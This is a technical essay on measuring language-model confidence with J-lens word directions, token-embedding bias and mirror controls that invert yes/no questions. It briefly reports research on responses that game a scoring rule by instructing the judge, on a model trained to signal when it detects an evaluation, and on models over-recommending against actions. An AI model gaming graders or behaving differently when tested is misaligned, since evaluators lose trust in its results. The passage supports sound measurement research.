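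## Reading confidence through word directions, and the bias words bring

A word direction gives a confidence score without using correctness labels. The researcher chooses some words that express certainty and some that express doubt, finds the direction in the activations that favours one group over the other, and projects each new activation onto it to get the score. A good AUROC therefore can't come from patterns learned from correctness labels, whereas part of a trained probe's success may. But properties of the words other than their meaning, such as how common they are, can also affect the score.

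### From output words to a middle layer

At the last layer, a word direction is the difference between rows of the unembedding matrix, such as $u_{\text{certain}} - u_{\text{unsure}}$. Researchers often prefer an earlier layer because the last few mostly represent the token the model is about to write. However, a model may represent the same concept along different directions in different layers.

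The logit lens, a method from 2020, ignores this difficulty. It applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to a middle-layer activation, as if the remaining layers would leave the activation unchanged. The J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates what the remaining layers do. It measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final activation at that position and every later one. A matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

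$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $\bar J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

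Multiplying a last-layer word direction $d$ by $\bar J_\ell^\top$ carries it back to layer $\ell$. For example, suppose activations have two entries, and the layers after $\ell$ turn $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(2h_2, h_1)$. If "certain" and "unsure" differ along (1, 0) at the last layer, the gap between their logits depends only on $h_2$. Carrying (1, 0) back gives (0, 2), which reads $h_2$, whereas the logit lens would use (1, 0) unchanged at layer $\ell$ and read $h_1$.

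The averaging matters because a concept can affect the output in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to measure the model's general tendency to put the concept into words, including words it might write only several tokens later. The J-lens covers only concepts that have a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. It also replaces everything the later layers do with one linear map.

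Projecting an activation onto this kind of direction measures how strongly the activation inclines the model, on average, toward one group of words over another. The projection is a confidence score only to the extent that this inclination tracks the model's assessment of its answer.

### How U-Space turns words into a score

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used the J-lens to measure uncertainty in three open reasoning models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small 1.1. Its uncertainty score should be higher for wrong answers, so the score's AUROC measures how well it ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

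The words that define the directions, called anchor words, come from two published lists. One has 61 words that mark uncertainty in text, and the other has 348 words with average or higher ratings for certainty. A small language model sorts both lists into four categories:

| Category | Some uncertainty anchors | Some certainty anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear, bizarre | doubtless, clarifying, transpired |
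| Incompleteness | unknown, mystery, unexplained | unquestionably, determined, complete |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconsistent, controversial | conclusive, unambiguously, yep |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious, suspect | unequivocally, decisively, dignified |

After the removal of words that take more than one token, Gemma 4 has 54 uncertainty anchors and 325 certainty anchors. Braun and colleagues carry each anchor's output vector back to a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, which gives a vector $g_a$. They scale each of these to length 1 and average them within each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives the category's direction:

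$$\mu_c^{\pm} = \text{unit}\Bigl(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A_c^{\pm}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal A_c^{\pm}} \text{unit}(g_a)\Bigr), \qquad b_c = \text{unit}(\mu_c^{+} - \mu_c^{-})$$

where $\mathcal A_c^{+}$ and $\mathcal A_c^{-}$ are the uncertainty and certainty anchors for category $c$, and unit scales a vector to length 1. The subtraction cancels much of what the two groups have in common. The four directions overlap, so a final step adjusts them until they are perpendicular.

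To score an answer, they take the activation at the marker that closes the model's reasoning, scale it to length 1, and project it onto the four directions. This gives four readings, $\alpha$, which they combine into a "cone" score:

$$s = \text{softplus}\Bigl(2\,\frac{\alpha}{\lVert \alpha \rVert}\Bigr), \qquad A_{\text{cone}} = \lVert s \rVert$$

The function softplus$(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small positive ones, so a positive reading for ambiguity still counts when the reading for conflicting evidence is negative. The score is 2.63 when all four readings are equal and positive, 2.44 when one is positive and the other three are zero, 1.91 when two are positive and two are negative, all of equal size, and 0.63 when all four are equal and negative.

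Dividing by $\lVert \alpha \rVert$ removes the effect of the readings' overall size, so the cone score depends only on how the readings for the four categories compare with one another. Four readings of 0.01 give the same score, 2.63, as four readings of 0.3, even though an activation with readings of 0.01 has almost nothing to do with any of the anchor words.

The final score multiplies the cone score by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over its reasoning:

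$$S = A_{\text{cone}} \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 have an entropy of about 0.52. This half of the score uses no anchor words and is a form of token-probability confidence with the sign reversed.

### What the words add to entropy

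Braun and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover exam questions, graduate-level questions, olympiad mathematics and trivia. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.696 for the best other method they tested. The table reports the two halves of the score separately because this comparison doesn't show whether the anchor words helped. The last three columns compare only answers of similar length, because wrong answers tend to be longer.

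| Model | Entropy | Cone | Both | Entropy, similar length | Cone, similar length | Both, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.743 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral | 0.608 | 0.685 | 0.657 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.659 | 0.669 | 0.692 |

Over all answers, the cone score alone did as well on average as the cone score multiplied by entropy. Multiplying by entropy raised the AUROC for Qwen3.5, lowered it by the same amount for Magistral, and made almost no difference for Gemma 4. Among answers of similar length, the combination beat the better of the two scores by 0.007 to 0.021 in all three models. The word directions therefore carry some information about correctness that entropy lacks, but the advantage of combining them is small and depends on how answer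 length is handled.

Labels would have helped on familiar questions. A logistic regression trained on 256 marked answers from the same benchmark averaged an AUROC of 0.785, well above the cone score's 0.710. Applied to the other three benchmarks, its average fell to 0.641. A difference-of-means probe fell only from 0.732 to 0.701, so a word direction was about as good as a simple probe from a different benchmark. (The probe results come from one run and the cone results from three.)

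### Is the score reading uncertainty?

The cone score might just detect words of doubt in the model's reasoning. To test this, Braun and colleagues used the number of distinct uncertainty anchors in each reasoning text as a score. Its AUROC was 0.559 for Gemma 4, 0.604 for Qwen3.5 and 0.634 for Magistral, well below the cone score's for each model. When they subtracted the number of certainty anchors, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in all three models, so confident vocabulary was associated with wrong answers.

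In another check, they looked only at the 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts that contained none of the uncertainty anchors. Among answers of similar length, the AUROC was 0.686, almost the same as the 0.684 for the full set. But this was for the combined score, which includes entropy, and entropy doesn't depend on anchor words. The same check on the cone score alone would be more informative.

They also used the J-lens to list the tokens that each activation at the end of the reasoning most strongly favoured. An uncertainty word appeared among the top 15 in at most 0.1% of cases. The cone score evidently measures a slight tilt in the activation, not a word that the model is close to saying.

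Some evidence suggests that the categories correspond to differences in the model's activations. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether something was uncertain, without using words of doubt. In one pair, two vans hold different numbers of crates, and one prompt says that "it" was three-quarters full while the other says that "the morning van" was. For each category, they averaged the difference in activations over twelve pairs and decoded the result with the J-lens. In Qwen3.5, the ambiguity pairs gave "ambiguous", the conflicting-evidence pairs gave "controversial", and the incompleteness pairs gave mostly words for "cannot" in several languages. So uncertainty in a question moves activations toward related words. But the uncertainty here comes from the prompts themselves, and a model can also be wrong about a clear question.

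Braun and colleagues describe their steering results as causal evidence. When they added one of the directions to Qwen3.5's activations, the model began to hedge on simple questions. They give examples but no rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the effect is. The effect is also largely expected, because a J-lens direction for "doubtful" is an estimate of which change to the activation makes the model more likely to say "doubtful". Hedging after steering therefore doesn't show that the model's own uncertainty about an answer lies along the same direction.

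Another experiment in *U-Space* shows that a word direction can have a high AUROC without measuring what its name suggests. The researchers built a direction to recognize responses that exploit a scoring rule, for example by telling the judge to give a high score. This time, the J-lens supplied the anchor words, which included "joke", "fake" and "bizarre". The direction had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on held-out examples, but it worked best on responses that looked absurd and worst on ones that read like ordinary text, such as those with plausible fabricated citations. The researchers conclude that it doesn't detect an intention to cheat. The uncertainty directions may have a similar problem, since "bizarre", "deceptive" and "dubious" express strangeness or disapproval as well as doubt.

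### Evidence plus bias

Token-embedding bias is the part of a score that comes from the chosen words or answer tokens themselves. Calling the rest "evidence", meaning whatever reflects the model's assessment of its answer, the score for answer $i$ is

$$s_i = e_i + b_i$$

A researcher can measure only the sum, and needs another experiment, such as inverting the question, to separate the two parts. But the formula already shows which kinds of bias can affect which metrics.

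Consider a prompt that asks the model whether its answer is correct, where the score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Suppose the evidence is well calibrated, but a habit of answering "Yes" adds 1.5 to every score. The sigmoid function turns the scores into probabilities:

| Evidence | Probability from the evidence | Probability with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 82% |
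| 1 | 73% | 92% |

The model now looks badly overconfident, but a constant shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, as it did in the ten-answer example. Bias can affect the AUROC only through the second bracket of

$$s_i - s_j = (e_i - e_j) + (b_i - b_j)$$

which is zero if the bias is the same for every answer.

A bias that differs between answers can raise or lower the AUROC. Suppose the evidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

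| Bias | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, or the same for every answer | 0.76 |
| Varies with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to correctness | 0.69 |
| Varies as much, but is 0.5 higher on average for correct answers | 0.77 |
| Varies as much, but is 0.5 lower on average for correct answers | 0.60 |

Bias that is unrelated to both the evidence and correctness acts as noise and usually lowers the AUROC. To inflate the AUROC, the bias has to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, unless it happens to cancel errors in the evidence, which is very unlikely. In the third row, the AUROC is slightly higher than with no bias, and the researcher could not tell from the AUROC alone that part of it came from the words.

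For a constant bias to cancel, the score must also be a plain sum, which the cone score is not. Suppose one answer has readings of 0.1 in all four categories and another has readings of 0.3 in all four. Both score 2.63. If the anchor words lower every reading by 0.2, the readings become −0.1 and 0.1, and the scores become 0.63 and 2.63, so the two answers are no longer tied.

Multiplying the cone score by entropy causes the same problem. An answer with a cone score of 1.0 and an entropy of 0.30 has a product of 0.30, and one with 0.6 and 0.45 has a product of 0.27. Adding 1 to both cone scores changes the products to 0.60 and 0.72, which reverses their order. Braun and colleagues subtract each category's average reading before drawing token-by-token maps of uncertainty, which would remove a constant bias, but their formula for the overall score doesn't include this step.

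### Where the bias comes from

**Word frequency.** Models tend to give common words higher logits regardless of context. A replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 small and medium, two old and very small models, shows how much this can matter. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each token's logit, and this constant correlates at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next-token prediction from earlier layers, in all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one.

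The frequency constant didn't cause that failure, since the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens in the small model after its removal. But much of both lenses' apparent accuracy came from the constant. Removing it worsened the right token's median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Another variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, did better than the logit lens in 7 of the 11 layers, even though its output barely depended on the text. Its top choices over 60 prompts were just nine different tokens, all of them common filler such as commas.

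This replication used at most 150 text sequences to estimate the Jacobian, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about the J-lens in large models. The replication also ranks tokens within one activation, where each word's constant directly affects the ranking, whereas AUROC compares activations, so the constant cancels for a plain projection. Word frequency can inflate a confidence AUROC only if its effect differs between answers, for instance because some topics bring out rarer words and are also harder.

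When an activation projects positively onto a token's output vector, a longer vector produces a larger logit, which can bias the confidence score. Suppose the vector for "certain" has length 2, the vector for "unsure" has length 1, and an activation's projection onto each word's direction is $k$. The score should be 0, but the raw difference in logits is $2k - k = k$. The bias therefore grows when the text is related to both words, as a question about certainty might be. *U-Space* avoids this by scaling every anchor's vector to length 1.

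Anchor words in the prompt can bias a confidence reading. A question about a mystery novel contains one of the uncertainty anchors in *U-Space*, and a problem that involves completing the square may contain one of the certainty anchors. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens readings do not merely repeat the input, but a word in the prompt can still affect later activations. This bias varies between questions and can easily correlate with correctness. Suppose half of a set of problems contain the word "complete", and the model gets 80% of those right but only 50% of the others. A score that detects only that word would have an AUROC of 0.66.

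**Answer habits.** A model's preference for "Yes", "True" or the first option in a list affects any score that compares answer tokens. If the preference is constant, it harms only calibration. But it may vary, because a model might output "Yes" more readily for long answers or ones in a familiar format.

### How much the choice of words matters

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much results can change when only the words change. They studied whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, rather than whether its answers are correct. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to include the symbol § in its response when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. They then applied the J-lens to earlier activations to predict whether the symbol would appear, scoring each activation by the probability the lens assigned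 to lists of words.

The median AUROC over four datasets was 0.531 with a list from Gurnee and colleagues ("fictional" and "simulation"), and 0.717 with a longer list that set evaluation words such as "test", "benchmark" and "score" against deployment words such as "customer" and "real". Both readings came from the same activations, just before the model started its reasoning. The longer list raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.821 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and from 0.542 to 0.777 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

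The 0.717 probably overstates how well the longer list would do on other datasets. It comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the activations, at the best of 11 positions, and Donnelly and colleagues picked both on the same four datasets. A researcher who tries many lists of confidence words and reports the best AUROC has the same problem, even though constructing the direction uses no labels.

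The BBH results also contain an unusually clear case of bias that varies with the item. Every BBH prompt in the study begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. At the first word of the prompt, the model hasn't yet read the task, so it can't assess it. At that position, the longer list still had an AUROC of 0.975, while the two-word list had an AUROC of 0.022. Both scores reflected the difference between "Answer" and "Make", and the choice of list determined whether that difference looked like nearly perfect detection or its opposite. A researcher who flipped the sign for the two-word list would have reported an AUROC of 0.978.

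## Mirror controls: inverting the question

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether its answer is correct and uses the log-odds of "Yes" as the confidence score. To separate the model's assessment of the answer from any preference for the word "Yes", the researcher can also ask whether the answer is wrong and measure the log-odds of "Yes" again. A preference for "Yes" would raise both scores, but if the original score reflected the model's assessment, answers that scored high on the first question should score low on the second.

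"Mirror control" is a convenient label for this procedure, not an established name. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) call it a balanced key and trace it to a 1946 paper on psychological tests. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) uses "mirror instrument" for a related set of prompts.

### Recovering the evidence and the bias

As before, let $e_i$ and $b_i$ be the evidence and the bias for answer $i$. Positive evidence means that the model judges the answer to be correct, and positive bias favours "Yes". The direct score $d_i$ and the mirrored score $m_i$ are then

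$$d_i = b_i + e_i, \qquad m_i = b_i - e_i$$

and adding or subtracting them separates the two parts:

$$e_i = \frac{d_i - m_i}{2}, \qquad b_i = \frac{d_i + m_i}{2}$$

The table applies this to two imaginary models, each of which has given one correct answer and one wrong one.

| Model | Answer | "Is it correct?" | "Is it wrong?" | Evidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
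| A | Wrong | +1 | +2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | Correct | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | Wrong | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Log-odds of +2 and +1 are probabilities of 88% and 73%, so both models answer "Yes" whether asked if an answer is correct or if it is wrong. Model A's scores still contain information about correctness, because the correct answer has the higher score on the direct question and the lower one on the mirrored question. Its AUROC therefore goes from 1 to 0. Model B's correct answer has the higher score on both questions, perhaps because it is short or in a familiar format, so the AUROC stays at 1.

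The two models have identical direct scores, so a researcher can't tell them apart from those scores alone. The researcher can distinguish them with the mirrored question by checking whether the ranking reverses, not just whether "Yes" becomes "No".

Real scores usually fall between these extremes. The next table adds the mirrored question to the earlier simulated example, in which a bias varies with a standard deviation of 1.

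| Bias | Direct AUROC | Mirrored AUROC | AUROC of half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for every answer | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Varies, unrelated to correctness | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Varies, 0.5 higher on average for correct answers | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Varies, 0.5 lower on average for correct answers | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Varies, 0.5 higher for correct answers, with no evidence at all | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

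A direct AUROC of 0.76 or 0.77 could come from a score with no harmful bias or from one raised by the bias, and the mirrored AUROC shows which. In this example, the two AUROCs sum to 1 when the bias favours neither group, to more than 1 when it favours correct answers, and to less than 1 when it favours wrong ones.

Half the difference may also have a higher AUROC because it averages two prompts. If each prompt adds its own random noise to the score, averaging reduces the noise. A fair comparison would therefore be with the average of two direct questions, such as "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the answer right?".

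With an internal direction, the researcher has to work out in advance whether the score should reverse. The score on a direction that separates "Yes" from "No" should reverse just as the output does. But the score on a direction for "certain" minus "unsure" need not, because a model that is certain the answer is correct should be equally certain that it isn't wrong. A better pair of questions for this direction is "How certain are you that the answer is correct?" and "How certain are you that the answer is wrong?". A trained probe's score may also stay the same if the probe reads a stored judgment of the answer, since the answer hasn't changed. The unchanged score is then not evidence of bias.

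### What different inversions remove

Researchers can invert the proposition, the answer labels or the rating scale.

| What changes | Example | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | "Is the answer correct?" becomes "Is the answer wrong?" | Preference for "Yes" or "No" | Tendency to judge answers correct |
| Answer labels | "X if correct, Y if incorrect" becomes "Y if correct, X if incorrect" | Preference for a letter | Tendency to judge answers correct, or to pick the verdict the prompt mentions first |
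| Rating scale | 100 for certainty becomes 0 for certainty | Preference for high or low numbers | Tendency to judge answers correct, or to stay near the middle of the scale |

None of the three removes a tendency to judge answers correct. Such a tendency makes the model more likely to call an answer correct and less likely to call it wrong, just as real evidence that the answer is correct would. For instance, the higher confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for answers in the assistant's turn could remain under all three.

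Swapping labels has the advantage that the model only has to use a new code for its reply, rather than interpret an inverted question. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) swaps labels with the X and Y prompts in the table. The algebra stays the same, with the log-odds of "X" replacing those of "Yes".

Questions with more than two options need a fuller version of the swap, in which every option appears once under every letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) did this with 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks and compared two corrections. One divides each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter. The other multiplies each option's probabilities from two runs, one with the options in a given order and one with them reversed. With two options, this product is the same calculation as a mirror control,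 because the log-odds of "correct" are $b + e$ in one order and $-(b - e)$ in the other, which sum to $2e$.

Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy depended on which letter held the right answer. But multiplying the probabilities removed about a third of the cases in which reordering changed the model's choice, while dividing by a general preference removed almost none. Some of that stability came from models consistently choosing the same wrong option, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

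Reversing a rating scale works in a similar way. If $r$ is the rating when 100 means certainty and $r'$ the rating when 0 does, the combined confidence is $(r + 100 - r')/2$. A model that writes 95 on both scales gets (95 + 5)/2 = 50, as it would for any other repeated number. A model that writes 95 and then 10 gets 92.5. Dai and Wang changed the ends of the scale, but high numbers always meant high confidence, so their experiments could not separate confidence from a preference for high numbers.

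*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) reports a reversed scale for a different trait, the tendency to treat unequal positions as balanced. The average score for 18 models was 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 4.37 on the reversed scale, equivalent to 1.63 on the original. Five developers kept the same ranking. The models chose between phrases in a shuffled order and never wrote a number, so the agreement is a check on the items and their scoring but can't rule out a preference for certain numbers.

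### Word, position and verdict

Inverting the question doesn't show why a model prefers "Yes" or "No". Huang studied this with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and twenty moral dilemmas. The models said whether they approved of a course of action, or whether they opposed it, and the prompt listed either "yes" or "no" first. Huang measured the bias as

$$b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $p_+$ is how often the model supported the action when "yes" meant support, and $p_-$ how often it did so when "no" meant support. A model that ignored the wording would have a bias of 0, and one that always said "no" would have a bias of −1.

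For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's figures imply it was −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum, −0.70, measures the pull toward the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, measures the pull toward whichever option came last. A researcher who only used prompts with "yes" first would have attributed the whole −0.91 to the word "no".

GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on the yes/no questions (−0.08). Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied which letter stood for which verdict. Luna now had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whichever letter represented it. Apparently, a bias against the word "yes" had cancelled out this bias in the original questions. A bias estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has no biases. The evidence estimate is safer because inverting the question switches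 the side that both biases favour, which removes them from the estimate.

Huang also found that the bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one side. This follows from measuring bias in probabilities. The constant bias of 1.5 in the earlier "Yes" example raised 50% to 82%, but it would raise 99% only to 99.8%. A model can look unbiased on easy questions and biased on hard ones even though its preference for a word is the same on both. Measuring bias in log-odds avoids this when the probabilities are available.

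### Whether models prefer "Yes" or "No"

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that the direction of the bias varies among language models, with some strongly favouring "yes" and others "no". The study therefore scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no". If these were 95% and 45%, the average of 70% would hide the model's poor accuracy on "no" questions.

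Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reaches a more specific conclusion, that models lean toward "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun asked five models about legal texts in several ways, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". A model that answered by content would say "Yes" to exactly one question in each such pair, and so average 50%. The counts for the English tasks give a different result:

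| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models favoured "Yes" and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing the number of "No" replies with the number of times the model chose the second option in a neutral question, such as "Void" in a choice between "Valid" and "Void". In the "disagree" version, "No" means the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent, it would have said "No" to "Do you disagree?" 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times, which Braun counts as an increase over the 479 times it chose the second option.

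The plain yes/no questions support a lean toward "No", since every model picked the first option less often when it had to say "Yes" to do so. But the neutral question always named that option first, so a preference for first-named options could also explain the drop. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

*FramingQA* (2026) compared questions whose wording favoured the right answer, a wrong answer or neither. Across models, mean accuracy was 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right answer, 55% to 62% when it was neutral, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. A yes/no question can't provide a neutral baseline like this, because it has to name one of the two possibilities. If naming a possibility makes the model more inclined to accept it, the effect is the same as a preference for "Yes", and comparing the original and inverted questions removes it.

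Another way to check for a yes-bias is to ask a question whose answer is clearly "No", but this can go wrong. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) added a vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. As a control, the paper added vectors in the same way and asked "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" averaged −0.006 on the control question and had a correlation of 0.999 with the same difference on the detection question. The paper concluded that the model had no general bias toward "Yes", despite this correlation.

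A difference near zero means the model was about equally likely to say "Yes" and "No" to 1+1=3, when it should have strongly favoured "No". The correlation is what we would expect if the injected vectors pushed the model toward the same word on both questions. Asking whether the model's activations were free of injected thoughts would have been more informative, because real detection should then make "No" more likely.

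### Reluctance to act or preference for "No"

Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to find out why many models seem reluctant to recommend an action. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule gives every question an evidence score, $\Delta U$, which measures how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal. For example, if normal humidity is 0, a very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so $\Delta U = |-2| - |0| = 2$. In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the same humidifier gives $\Delta U = |3| - |5| = -2$. The right answer is "Yes" when the score is positive.

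For each model, they fitted the curve

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \Delta U) = \sigma\bigl(a(\Delta U - \tau)\bigr)$$

where $a$ measures how well the model distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and $\tau$ is the evidence at which it becomes more likely than not to say "Yes". A positive $\tau$ means that the model says "Yes" less often than it should. It was positive in 18 of the 21 models for which the researchers could estimate it well with reasoning turned off.

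They then asked 16 models three reversed questions: whether using the tool would be an unwise choice, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it was a mistake. "No" now meant that the model recommended the tool. After recoding the answers to account for this, they split the thresholds into two parts:

$$\tau_{\text{wise}} = \tau_d + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{reversed}} = \tau_d - b$$

Here $\tau_d$ is the threshold on the evidence and $b$ is the preference for the word "No". Because the recoding has already flipped the reversed answers, half the sum now gives $\tau_d$ and half the difference gives $b$, the opposite of the formulas for confidence scores. The table shows two models of each kind, with thresholds averaged over the reversed questions.

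| Model | Threshold, "wise" | Threshold, reversed | Evidence threshold $\tau_d$ | Preference for "No" $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" whatever the researchers asked, so they seemed cautious when "No" meant not using the tool and reckless when it meant using it. Phi-4 and Gemma 2 27B usually advised against the tool in both cases. Of the 16 models, seven kept a positive threshold under all three reversed questions, and four switched to a negative one under all three.

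Ordinary rewording didn't reveal this difference. When Dong and colleagues replaced "a wise choice" with phrases such as "the right tool" or "makes sense", at least 15 of the 16 models still had a positive threshold each time, including at least three of the four that simply preferred "No". A result that holds across many paraphrases may therefore still come from a preference for one answer word, if that word means the same thing in every paraphrase.

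The remaining five models gave results that were mixed or couldn't be fitted properly. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B kept a positive threshold for "unwise" and "mistake" but not for "avoid", so a study with only one reversed question could have reached either conclusion about them, depending on which word it used. The paper reports that 12 of the 16 models stay conservative once the preference for "No" is removed, but the evidence is much stronger for the seven consistent models than for these five. Some thresholds also fall outside the questions' evidence range of −3 to +3, so only their signs are reliable.

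JEV is a model that returns a probability instead of words, so it has no answer word to prefer and can serve as a check on the method. Its estimated preference was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, which is consistent with zero.

A constant preference can't change AUROC, so these results don't show that biased words can produce a good ranking. Testing that requires comparing the direct and mirrored scores for each answer, as in the example with models A and B.

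Reversed questions also help interpret steering. Dong and colleagues steered models toward acting and trained copies of them to behave the same way without steering. On the yes/no questions, most of the change switched sign when they reversed the wording, so the copies had mainly learned to say "Yes". But on two benchmarks without yes/no answers, the copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B shifted toward acting more than copies that had learned only to favour "Yes", so a preference for that word doesn't explain all of the change. Steering experiments on confidence need the same check if the outcome is a "Yes" or "True" reply.

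### Contrast pairs in activations

A well-known method for reading a model's activations also compares opposite versions of a claim. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds "Yes" and "No" to the same statement to make a contrast pair, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." It then trains a probe on the activations without telling it which statements are true. As Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, set out the method, the probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes the average of

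$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The final score for a statement is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p^+ + 1 - p^-\bigr)$$

This is half the difference between the two probabilities, plus 0.5, so anything that raises both by the same amount cancels.

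But a probe can meet both requirements without detecting truth. A probe that responds only to the final word can give every "Yes" version 1 and every "No" version 0, for a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the average activation of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and doing the same for "No". This removes any difference between the words that is the same for every statement, but not one that varies with the statement.

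Farquhar and colleagues objected more generally in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy the CCS conditions. For example, a probe could output 1 when a statement about a president is followed by "Yes" or any other statement is followed by "No", and 0 otherwise. The two outputs for each statement add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is again 0, even though the probe only detects whether a statement is about a president.

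The same objection applies to mirror controls for confidence. If a model calls answers with famous names correct and answers with obscure names wrong, its scores will reverse perfectly when the question is inverted. The reversal shows that the score follows the proposition and not the word "Yes", but it doesn't show what the model based its judgment on.

Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth, including CCS, could fail on statements containing "not". The probes may have failed because they read activations from a late layer. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post about their paper, questioned that choice and suggested an intermediate layer, where activations may represent concepts more than particular tokens.

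Sadiekh and colleagues extend CCS by applying it to a statement and its opposite, which gives four probabilities. Their statements are harmful or safe claims, not answers to factual questions, but the comparison would work for either. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

$$\text{CI} = p^+\,\bar p^+ + p^-\,\bar p^-$$

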